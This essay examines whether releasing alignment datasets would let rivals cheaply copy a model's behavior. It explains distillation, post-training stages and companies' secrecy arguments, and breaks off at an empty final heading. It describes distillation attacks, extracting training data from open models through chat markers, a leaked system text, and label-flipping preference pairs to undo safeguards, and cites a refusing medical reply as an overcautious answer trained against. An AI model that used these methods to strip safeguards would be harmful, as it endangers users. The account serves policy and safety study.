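# Would releasing alignment datasets let rivals cheaply copy a model's behavior?

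## What alignment data and distillation are

An alignment dataset is a set of training examples that a developer uses to shape how a language model behaves, including what it refuses, how honest it is, what tone it takes and which values it acts on. AI companies rarely publish these datasets. One commercial argument for keeping them secret is that a rival with the data could train another model to behave the same way for a small part of what the original developer spent. But a rival can already send questions to most of these companies' models for a fee and train on the answers, without the dataset. The argument for secrecy therefore holds only if the data would give a rival something that the answers do not.

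### From base model to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training on a huge body of text produces a *base model*, which only continues the text it receives. If the text is a question about a drug, a base model may add three more questions, because many web pages continue that way. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant with particular skills, manners and limits.

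Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), makes a good example because Ai2 released the data along with the model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of training and reports gains from each. The first is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts, token by token. The second uses *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Ai2 trained on these with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Other developers use such pairs to train a separate scoring model. The third stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Olmo 3's rewards are "verifiable", meaning that a program can check the answer, such as a sum or a piece of code. Developers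 need graders for conduct, because no program can check whether a reply to a frightened patient was kind and candid.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the first two of those stages and listed their data as 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The SFT examples include 227,579 for tool use and 186,345 for Python algorithms, which teach skills. The term "alignment dataset" covers only the post-training data meant to shape conduct. The boundary is blurry, since one good answer to a medical question teaches tone, caution and a fact about a drug at once.

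Datasets that teach conduct can be small. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the data used to train Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. One set contains 3 million tokens, or more than two million words, of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Another contains about 12,000 short stories, totaling 30 million tokens. By comparison, Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training, puts the public SFT set Tülu 3 (2024) at roughly 500 million tokens and the reasoning set OpenThoughts 3 (2025) at roughly 10 billion.

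### What the records look like

Suppose someone asks a model whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can have ibuprofen for a sore back. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Here is one invented record of each main kind of alignment data.

| Kind of record | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "My dad is on warfarin and his back is killing him. Can he take ibuprofen?" |
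| Example answer | "Best not to. Ibuprofen on top of warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Ask his pharmacist today whether paracetamol would suit him, and get urgent help if he has black stools or hits his head." |
| Preference pair | Better: the answer above. Worse: "I'm not able to give medical advice. Please consult a professional." |
| Rubric | Names the bleeding risk: +5. Points to a safer option and someone to ask: +3. Plain, calm wording: +1. Declines to engage: −2. |
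| RL task | The prompt, a setting (a pharmacy's app with a tool for looking up drug interactions) and the rubric as the source of reward. No answer. |
| Reasoning trace | "Real interaction, real danger. He's asking for someone else and may act tonight. A refusal leaves him guessing. Say no first, then the alternative, then the warning signs." |
| Synthetic document | A short story about an AI on a night helpline that gets this question, is tempted to recite a disclaimer, and gives the warning instead. |

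Models have replaced people as the main writers of example answers, and Lambert concludes that synthetic data "has largely won" for SFT. Producing an example can take several steps. For the ethical-advice set, Kutasov and colleagues split Claude's *constitution* (Anthropic's long statement of the character and values it wants the model to have) into sections and generated a difficult scenario for each. Claude drafted and revised the user's message, answered it under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. The finished record holds only the message and the final answer.

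A preference pair adds an answer the developer did not want. The rejected reply in the table is harmless and polite, so a reader who saw only the good answer might never guess that the developer was training against replies like the rejected one. People or a model can choose the preferred answer. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model receives a prompt, two answers and some written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026, free for anyone to use, and explained that Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data: material for learning the constitution, conversations where it might apply, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on some subjects, such as medical advice.

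A *rubric* is a list of written criteria for grading an answer. Lambert describes some rubrics that separate hard rules, which an answer must pass, from softer principles such as clarity, and others that weight the criteria and give negative points for common mistakes. During RL, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each against the rubric, and training shifts the model toward the high-scoring answers. An RL task therefore doesn't need to include an example answer, because its value lies in the situation it presents and how answers are graded.

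A *reasoning trace* is the working that a model writes before its answer, and developers often hide or summarize it. Synthetic documents look like ordinary web text or fiction and contain no request to the model. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the format matters by converting sets of documents about the constitution into question-and-answer chats and training separate models on each version. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of recall and of invented facts, but the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers' explanation is that a model picks up knowledge from documents, as it did in its first training, and learns from chats how to use it.

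### Distillation in the original sense

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The word is older than chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to move what a large, slow network had learned into a small one that was cheap to run. Their networks sorted images and sounds into classes. For each class $i$ such a network computes a raw score, or logit, $v_i$, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

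$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

The temperature, $T$, is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. The paper uses the example of a photograph of a BMW. With invented logits of 10 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and −4 for "carrot", the teacher gives BMW 99.97 percent at $T=1$ and the other two almost nothing. At $T=5$ the probabilities are about 79, 16 and 5 percent. The student can now learn that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which the label "BMW" alone would not teach it.

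Write $s_i$ for the student's probabilities at the same temperature, and $s_y^{(1)}$ for the probability that the student gives the correct class $y$ at temperature 1. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is a weighted average of two terms:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log s_i\Big) + (1-\alpha)\Big(-\log s_y^{(1)}\Big)$$

The first term is smallest when the student's whole distribution equals the teacher's. The second term rewards the right answer, and the three researchers got their best results by giving it a much lower weight than the first. Raising the temperature $T$ scales down the training signal from the first term by about $1/T^2$, and multiplying that term by $T^2$ restores the balance.

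On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors, and a smaller one (the student) made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. The student made 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one number in the student, its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

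### Distillation from text

A language model also picks from a list of classes: at each position in a text it chooses one token from its vocabulary. The 2015 method carries over directly. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $J$ tokens, the student matches the teacher's probability for every token $k$ in the vocabulary $V$ at every position:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k\in V} p(k\mid x,y_{<j})\,\log s(k\mid x,y_{<j})$$

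Here $y_{<j}$ stands for the part of the answer that comes before position $j$. Someone who has only the teacher's written answer can still compute a simpler loss:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log s(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

This is the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher writing the example answers. Training this way is also what most people now mean by distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines the term broadly, as a weaker model learning from a stronger one's outputs, and calls the practice widely used and legitimate. *The distillation panic*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes it as an industry standard and notes that the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models. Distillation by an outsider who sees only the teacher's text answers is more narrowly called *imitation*.

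The two losses aim at the same target. If the teacher's answers are random draws from its own distribution, the average of $L_{\text{text}}$ over many draws is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log s(y\mid x)\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,s)$$

The first term, the teacher's entropy, measures the randomness in the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between teacher and student and reaches zero only when they agree. With enough answers, text alone could in principle train a sufficiently capable student to match the teacher, at least on the prompts the rival sends. But each answer gives little information about the teacher's probabilities. If a model refuses some borderline request one time in fifty, an imitator needs hundreds of answers to that request to estimate the rate.

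A further drawback of training on the teacher's text is that the student practises continuing what the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own writing, where one mistake makes the next more likely. Lambert cites a theoretical result from robot learning in which the accumulated error can grow with the square of the task's length, though he calls it more of an analogy for language models. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write and the teacher score each token the student chose. In the theory, error then grows only in proportion to length.

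### What an API returns

An *API* is the paid interface through which outside programs send prompts to a model and receive answers. Full-distribution matching and on-policy distillation both need the teacher's probabilities, which the newest commercial models do not supply through their APIs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists as unsupported the settings that request token probabilities. Claude accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists those settings as ignored and the field for probabilities as always empty. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why probabilities had worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then stopped. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

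Some models still return probabilities for a few tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, gives a maximum of the 20 most likely tokens per position, a small fraction of the vocabulary. Even complete probabilities would be awkward to use because, as Lambert points out, token-by-token matching needs a student and a teacher that split text into tokens in the same way. That is usual within one company's family of models but unusual between companies.

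Reasoning traces are mostly out of reach as well. Closed APIs stopped returning them, by Lambert's account, and Anthropic offers a summary of Claude's.

A rival can use an API to collect a model's judgments as well as its answers. It can show the model two replies and ask which is better, or ask it to check a student model's work. Interconnects lists preference data and verification for RL among the ordinary uses of distillation, alongside example answers. These judgments come from the finished model and may differ from the labels and rubrics its developer used.

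### Four things that "behavior" can mean

Whether a student model has copied its teacher's behavior depends on which behavior one checks. *Style* covers tone, length, layout and favorite phrases. It shows in nearly every answer, so almost any sample will contain it. *Values and refusals* cover what the model declines to do, how it acts under pressure and whose interests it puts first. Many of these show only on unusual prompts. *Factual knowledge* comes largely from the base model's original training. *Skill at tasks*, such as writing a working program or reviewing a patient's prescriptions, draws on both the base model and reinforcement learning.

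A copy can reproduce some of these without the others. An imitator of the model in the warfarin example might match its calm, brisk tone and its policy of warning plainly instead of refusing, but then recommend aspirin, which is also dangerous with warfarin. A tester who scored only tone would call the copy a success. The distinction matters in practice for early imitation models such as Alpaca, which Stanford researchers trained in 2023 on the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model to 52,000 prompts. An alignment dataset bears mainly on style and on values and refusals, so the claim that releasing it would give away a model's "behavior" is strongest for those two, though a rival may care more about the other two.

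### The question as a comparison

Let $M(D,q)$ be a score for how closely a student matches the original model on prompts that neither the dataset nor the queries contained, when the rival trains a given base model on dataset $D$ and on the answers to $q$ queries. The *added value of release* is

$$M(D,q) - M(\text{no dataset},q)$$

at equal spending. If the rival has to pay to clean the data or train on it, that money comes out of the budget for queries. Each of the four parts of behavior has its own $M$, and so its own added value.

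The $q$ on both sides matters because a rival who is already querying the model can gain much less from the dataset than one who is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 0.20 for refusals, that the dataset alone raises this to 0.75, that queries alone raise it to 0.80, and that both together raise it to 0.84. The dataset adds 0.55 to the base model's score, but only 0.04 for the rival who was already querying. To put that smaller gain in money, one can ask how many extra queries the rival would need to reach 0.84 without the dataset. If some finite number is enough, the dataset is worth what those queries cost. If no number is enough, the dataset contains something the rival can't get through the API.

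The added value will be large if much of the effect comes from records that answers do not reveal, such as rejected replies, rubrics and hidden reasoning, or if choosing the prompts is the hard part. Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of ethical-advice conversations improved Claude's results on their tests of misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios modeled on those tests, which is some evidence that choosing the prompts can be the hard part. A rival could waste a large budget on the wrong prompts. High prices, or blocks that keep $q$ low, also increase the added value.

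If the model's ordinary answers already display the behavior and queries are cheap, a rival can copy it well from those answers, and the dataset would add little. Published recipes reduce the dataset's added value further, since a rival can follow the same steps using a different model to write the data. The copy may also fall short because of the rival's own base model, in which case neither more answers nor the original dataset will close the gap. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' base models may respond differently to the same training, so a dataset that works well on Claude could do less for a rival's model.

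## The argument that released data would hand rivals the behavior

No developer seems to have made the full commercial case for keeping alignment datasets secret. Parts of it appear in companies' statements about other things they withhold, mainly training details in general and reasoning traces.

### What developers have said

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as grounds for giving no details of the model's size, hardware, training method or "dataset construction". It discloses little about training except that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on public and licensed data, then tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers supply the reward. The following year, a Stanford University center that grades developers on transparency gave GPT-4 a zero on disclosure of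 data size, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* scorecard quotes the report's sentence about competition and safety as the justification. That sentence covers all the data without singling out alignment data. It also doesn't mention distillation, and a company can worry about rivals learning its methods without worrying about a cheap copy.

OpenAI came closer in September 2024, when it released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists "competitive advantage" among the factors behind that decision, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation. OpenAI explained the monitoring at some length but didn't explain the competitive advantage. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought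 models*, took it to mean that OpenAI didn't want other models training on reasoning it had paid to develop. Lambert similarly wrote in Interconnects that fear of distillation was "likely" why Google's Gemini models stopped showing users their reasoning. Both explanations are reasonable, but they are outsiders' inferences.

The o1 decision is somewhat relevant to behavior as well as skill. OpenAI had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, and said this reasoning helped the model resist *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's limits. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, o1-preview gave safe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the older GPT-4o. A rival with the raw traces might therefore have seen how o1 applied its rules to hard cases, and some alignment data contains similar material.

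Anthropic has been more explicit about copying, writing in February 2026 that competitors can use distillation to acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development. It repeated the claim in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and in October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The phrase doesn't specify how small the fraction is. In September Anthropic also wrote that Claude's API returns a coded reference to the raw reasoning, instead of the reasoning itself, "to mitigate the risk of unauthorized distillation".

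That statement is about reasoning traces. No developer appears to have named distillation as its reason for withholding alignment data, so anyone who attributes that reason to the companies is inferring it. The closest statement comes from nine researchers who did their work at Google DeepMind. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) write that alignment data is usually considered "a significant competitive asset". They warn that a model may recite some of its training data, in which case a competitor who distills the model is partly training on the original dataset. Their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls the data a developer's "secret recipe" and "a massive competitive advantage". But they are describing a leak, not giving a company's reason for keeping its files private. They also use "alignment data" broadly,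 for any targeted collection that steers a model, including sets that teach mathematics or the handling of long documents.

The inference from reasoning traces to alignment data has some support. A company that sells a model's answers but hides its reasoning must think the reasoning has extra value to somebody, and the same may be true of an alignment dataset, which is also material behind the answers. But the losses that developers describe are mostly losses of skill. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists four common targets of unauthorized distillation: mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, the processing of images and other media, and general reasoning. It does not list tone, honesty or refusals. A company could be right to fear that rivals will copy its model's coding ability, yet have little to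 lose from publishing how it taught the model to decline requests.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, counted curated human-written examples and rankings of answers among AI developers' trade secrets. Toner also called full datasets and training recipes commercially sensitive, but thought the public interest in seeing the goals a model learns to pursue far outweighs the harm of competitors seeing them. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish a version of these goals. The secrecy argument must therefore be about the examples used to teach the rules, since rivals can already read many of the rules.

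### The premises

Put together from these sources, the strongest version of the argument has four premises:

1. Post-training data is costly to make. Barbero and colleagues call it "expensive, proprietary data".
2. A small amount of it shapes a model strongly, which is why developers, as the same researchers put it, "curate smaller and targeted data bundles".
3. Anyone with a base model could train on it.
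4. A developer can't ration, monitor or recall copies of a published file, whereas it can watch an API account and close it.

If all four hold, publication would let rivals reproduce a model's behavior for much less than the original developer paid, and the developer could never undo it. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *What I learned this week* (2026), if companies can't stop copying, free models would catch up very quickly and the leading laboratories' long-run business would become less viable.

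Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and people can test them by counting costs and training models. Premise 4 is only partly empirical. Nobody can recall a file once others have copied it, but we would need evidence to know whether closing accounts stops a determined rival.

### Where the cost lies

None of the descriptions of alignment data as expensive includes a figure. Whole companies exist to supply training data, which is indirect evidence that developers pay a good deal for it. Toner mentions one, Mercor, as a major provider to leading American developers.

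When a model writes the data, though, the writing itself is cheap. Patel quotes a price of $25 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, the 3 million tokens of ethical-advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used on Claude would cost $75, or perhaps a few hundred dollars with drafts and revisions. If such a dataset is expensive, most of the money must go to the researchers' time, the training runs that compared datasets, and the datasets that didn't work. Kutasov and colleagues had to train on both the small set and a much larger one to learn that the small one matched it. A competitor who downloaded the small set would benefit from that comparison without paying for it.

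This is the best support for premise 1, but what the developer spent is the wrong measure, because a rival may not need to repeat the search. A test of the premise would compare the cost of using the file with the cost of following a published recipe or questioning the finished model.

### How much a small dataset can do

Alignment datasets are small next to the text that a base model learns from. Barbero and colleagues give the figures for OLMo 2, an earlier model in Ai2's open series. Its main pretraining collection takes up 22.4 terabytes, and its post-training used 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 reinforcement learning tasks. Even at a generous 10 kilobytes each, those 1.35 million records would fill about 13 gigabytes, or 0.06 percent of the size of the pretraining collection.

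A dataset's small size doesn't by itself show how strongly it affects a model, and the evidence on that comes from two different kinds of data. The bundles that Barbero and colleagues have in mind raise scores on particular benchmarks, so they mostly show that a little data can build skill. Kutasov and colleagues' conversations concern conduct, but the results are for Claude. Researchers could settle the matter by training several unrelated base models on increasing amounts of the same conduct data and checking how closely each one comes to resemble the original model on prompts that aren't in the data.

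However, a strong effect from little data would not clearly favor secrecy, because an imitator without the dataset would also need to buy fewer answers to teach the same behavior. Premise 2 supports secrecy only if the effective examples are hard to find or imitate as well as few. An imitator could easily replace a thousand ordinary good answers by querying the model, but could not easily replace a thousand prompts picked from a million after long testing.

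### Training on the file

Premise 3 is obviously true in its weakest sense. Base models are free to download, supervised fine-tuning on someone else's examples is routine, and a rival can train directly on preference pairs with DPO, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning tasks require more resources, since the rival must supply a grader, any tools the task involves, and enough computing power to generate and score many answers.

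The argument depends on a stronger claim, that the rival's model would behave like the original. Barbero and colleagues offer some support. They trained a base model on data extracted from another model and reported that it recovered "a meaningful amount of the original performance". But performance is a looser standard than behavior, since two models can solve the same arithmetic problems and still refuse different requests. Toner argues that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development, but that it works only as part of a larger training process and can't reproduce a model wholesale. The same limit ought to apply to a dataset, since the rival would still have to provide the base model and the knowledge it contains.

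### A file and an account

The most distinctive part of the secrecy argument is that a developer can limit the outputs a rival collects through an account, but can't limit access to a published file. The Frontier Model Forum notes that what a student model learns depends partly on how many outputs its trainers can obtain, so a developer can limit how well rivals copy the model by limiting its outputs. The developer could publish the file under a license that forbids competitors to train on it, but would have no log of who had trained on it. Publication would also end any trade-secret protection, because the law protects only what its owner keeps secret.

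In practice, the contrast is weaker on both sides. Banned accounts can be replaced. Anthropic reported in February that when it banned one account in a network of resellers, another took its place. Secret files also get stolen. Toner told the Senate that hackers had recently taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, much of it probably usable for training advanced models, and that sensitive information is already open to espionage while it sits inside a company. A developer deciding whether to publish is therefore comparing certain disclosure with some chance of a leak. Still, publishing exposes the data more widely, since a leak may reach only one thief.

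The argument has a larger gap, which is that premises 1 to 3 don't account for querying. It needs a further premise, that querying the model would not bring the rival nearly as close for the same money. Developers' own warnings make that premise harder to defend. If distillation already delivers a model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost, a dataset has less to add. The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers who collect answers to well-chosen prompts and train on them, "bypassing the need for manually curated training data". Patel guessed that a trillion tokens, costing $25 million, might be enough to capture most of what a leading model can do, though he said he had no idea whether the trillion was right.

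A defender of secrecy has two replies, both empirical. First, querying a model may transfer its skills well but its conduct badly, so the alignment dataset would supply what is missing. Second, querying may get harder. In October Anthropic reported early evidence that new defenses had cut the data reaching distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. If defenses like these hold, a published dataset will be more useful to rivals than it is now.

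### The safety version

Some of the same organizations worry more about what a copy would do than about lost revenue. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can let malicious actors reproduce a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". When Anthropic listed its reasons for concern in October, the first was the release of near-frontier models without matching safeguards.

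The worry extends easily to published datasets, though neither organization was writing about them. If a developer released all of its post-training data, a rival could keep the part that builds skill and discard the part that teaches restraint. This would take very little effort if the data came with labels, as the Olmo 3 data does, because the rival could delete the rows that contain refusals and train on the rest.

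This is a serious objection to releasing all the data, but a much weaker one to releasing only the alignment dataset, meaning the records that shape the model's conduct. A rival who discards those records gains nothing from the release, and a rival who trains on them probably ends up with a more careful model. The objection still applies where the alignment data overlaps with the other data, as in the warfarin answer. Preference pairs raise a different problem, since a hostile user can swap the labels and train a model toward the answers its developer rejected. Swapping the labels on the warfarin pair would produce a model that refuses too often, but doing so on a pair whose rejected answer contains working malware code would be much worse.

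A developer could remove dangerous subjects from the data before publication, but that might not be enough. Anthropic has reported that a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about either subject, apparently because it had picked up general reasoning ability. Whether conduct data would have the same effect probably depends on how much worked reasoning it includes. Short refusals and plain answers seem unlikely to make a model much better at biology, but long reasoning traces might. A developer could check before publishing by training a base model on the proposed release and testing it for dangerous skills.

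## The argument that release would add little or do good

The case for secrecy depends on two assumptions, that a published alignment dataset would give rivals something they lack and that this would harm someone. Critics dispute both. Some argue that rivals can already get a model's behavior by querying it, which would make the dataset redundant, and others that lack of data isn't what holds rivals back. Still others would welcome rivals copying a careful model's conduct. Most of these critics were writing about distillation or safety research rather than releasing datasets, so their arguments need some adapting.

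### Querying already supplies the behavior

In July 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Willison, wrote that distillation "is literally just querying the API" and that stopping it is "nearly impossible". Thompson wanted a US law against terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a company will struggle to call a model's ordinary outputs trade secrets, because anyone with an account can obtain them.

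A model's behavior looks especially easy to collect this way, because a developer can't hide it from rivals without also hiding it from customers. The developer may have worked for months to get the plain warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, but a rival can get it by asking, and can then keep it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). After enough queries, the rival has a file of prompts and good answers, which is much of what the SFT part of an alignment dataset contains.

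A model may even reproduce some of the original records nearly intact. Chat models use special markers, first introduced in post-training, to show where each speaker's turn begins. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn and had it generate text from there a million times. They then searched Ai2's SFT examples for the closest match to each result, comparing meaning instead of exact wording. One match had the same arithmetic problem and correct option, and differed in little except the wrong options. They estimate that a search for near-identical wording would have found at most a tenth as much. They also recovered prompts used in another open model's reinforcement learning.

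This trick depends on controlling the markers, which closed APIs don't normally allow. But a closed model has leaked training material too. In late 2025 Richard Weiss noticed that when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it sometimes included a long section about Claude's values. Weiss regenerated the response ten times, and the only change was one dropped parenthetical remark. Willison reported that Anthropic's Amanda Askell then confirmed the document was real. Anthropic later released the text as Claude's constitution.

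The leak is weaker evidence than it seems that release would add little. The constitution is a single text, and Anthropic presumably trained the model many times on it and on material about it. The model is much less likely to reproduce in full a preference pair that it saw once or twice.

Developers can also reply that querying is getting harder. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes Chinese developers rushing to Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their defenses. Rivals who want coding skill can switch models this way because several write good code, but they can't get Claude's conduct from Gemini, so a block on Claude would make its alignment data more valuable. But copying conduct may take few queries. Anthropic looks for "massive volume concentrated in a few areas", and a rival collecting 3 million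 tokens of ethical advice, the size of Anthropic's own set, might not stand out.

Collecting a model's answers may also be a poor way to copy its behavior. Anthropic found that training Claude on demonstrations of good behavior was often not enough. Its best results came from teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or from training on richer descriptions of its character. A rival that keeps only ordinary answers has mostly demonstrations. But it could also ask Claude for explanations, so this finding casts more doubt on careless imitation than on querying in general.

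### Data isn't what holds rivals back

Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, thinks a rival that obtained excellent data, whether from an API or from a published file, would still have most of the work left to do. He made this argument in February 2026 in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies, and developed it in August in *How distillation is used today*.

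The rival begins with supervised fine-tuning on perhaps a million prompts with answers from a stronger model. This gives the rival's model a habit of reasoning and a rough approach to each kind of problem. Lambert calls this stage "the start of a long, strenuous process". The rival next has to generate more examples, discard the bad ones, train on the rest, and then do a great deal of reinforcement learning.

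That last stage can't simply run on a teacher's answers. In its simplest form, RL adjusts the student's internal numbers, $\theta$, in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim s_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log s_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $s_\theta$ is the student and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The average runs over answers that the student itself writes, and higher rewards push the student harder toward the answers that earned them. A rival could try to correct for using a teacher's answers by multiplying each term by $s_\theta(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)$, the student's probability of writing that answer divided by the teacher's. But the newest closed models don't return $p$, and the correction behaves badly on long texts because it multiplies up token by token. If the student gives each token a probability 10 percent lower than the teacher does,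 the weight on a 1,000-token answer is $0.9^{1000}$, or roughly $10^{-46}$. The answer would have no effect on training.

So the rival has to generate the answers with its own model, on chips it owns or rents. Lambert says generation accounts for most of the computing in RL. RL also requires good software for producing, grading and training on huge numbers of answers. Lambert thinks the leading Chinese companies have built this software well, despite their shortage of chips.

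When post-training consisted mostly of SFT, answers from a stronger "teacher" model could account for much of the improvement over the base model. Developers now get more of the improvement from RL, so the teacher's share has shrunk, and he expects it to keep shrinking. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. People who build open reasoning datasets have had trouble improving them by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. A rival who lost access to Claude might therefore do about as well with a model that anyone can download.

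Some evidence supports Lambert. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed with its R1-Zero model that reinforcement learning can teach a base model to reason without any examples of reasoning, although the model's writing was hard to read and mixed languages. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek made far fewer of the queries Anthropic detected than the other two companies did, yet its models are among China's most powerful. Queries that Anthropic did not detect could weaken this evidence.

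Data that accounts for only a small share of a model's performance may still be a large benefit to a rival. A student model learns nothing useful through RL from a task it fails every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts at each problem. Only 0.16 percent of problems will then produce even one success to learn from. If training on a small set of good examples first raises the success rate to one in 20, 56 percent of problems will. RL would still produce most of the improvement, but it could hardly have started without those examples.

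Lambert concedes much of this. He thinks seeding is very useful when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. In February he wrote that distillation can bring "massive performance boosts" to a company that lacks a full training pipeline for some skill, and help it catch up much faster.

Catching up sooner has commercial value that a share of final performance doesn't measure. If a rival could reach the same result in nine months alone or six with a teacher model's answers, those answers would add nothing to its final score but would get it to market three months earlier. Nobody seems to have published a real figure for the time saved. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers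 said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sokhansanj seems right that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes and that a government body should study it.

Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, came away thinking that some of them lack good data. In the newsletter Interconnected, Xu writes that China has no full equivalent of the American firms that pay professionals to write and grade training data. Independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distill to fill the gap, whereas laboratories inside Alibaba or ByteDance can use data from their parent companies. But Xu expects the loss of distillation to be only "a temporary setback", because a data industry is fairly easy to build.

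Lambert's argument is mainly about skill, and it applies only partly to alignment data. A base model may almost never solve a hard physics problem, but it will sometimes write a kind or candid reply, so RL on conduct has something to reward from the start. The rival's difficulty is deciding which replies to reward. The rubrics and RL tasks in a released dataset could settle that, and they feed directly into the stage Lambert considers most important. The growth of RL therefore makes published example answers less valuable but probably makes published rubrics and tasks more valuable. Lambert also says that good prompts are often the hardest thing to get.

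### How the two arguments conflict

Two arguments imply that releasing an alignment dataset would add little, but for opposite reasons. The first is that rivals can already get the behavior by querying the model, and the second is that training on data does little to reproduce a model's behavior. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the original model, a rival might score 0.90 without the dataset and 0.91 with it if the first argument is right, or 0.30 and 0.31 if the second is. The dataset adds 0.01 in both cases, but the same rival can't start at both 0.90 and 0.30 for the same behavior. An experiment in which a distilled student closely matches its teacher would support the first argument and count against the second.

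Blocking rivals' queries to a model would make a published dataset more valuable to them only if training on such data is an effective way to copy the model's behavior. If it isn't, neither the block nor the dataset would matter much.

The two views are compatible if they apply to different parts of behavior. Perhaps a rival can copy a model's tone almost perfectly by querying it, while skill depends on the rival's own RL. This is plausible, but it leaves out values and refusals, which are a large part of what an alignment dataset teaches.

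Xu has suggested another reason not to worry, which Lambert relayed in Interconnects in May: rivals who depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had trained a Chinese model on OpenAI's answers similarly warned that too much distillation could stifle original work. This might reassure a government that cares about who is ahead, but it is less reassuring for a company, because a rival that stays slightly behind can still take its customers by charging less.

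### Copied alignment is welcome

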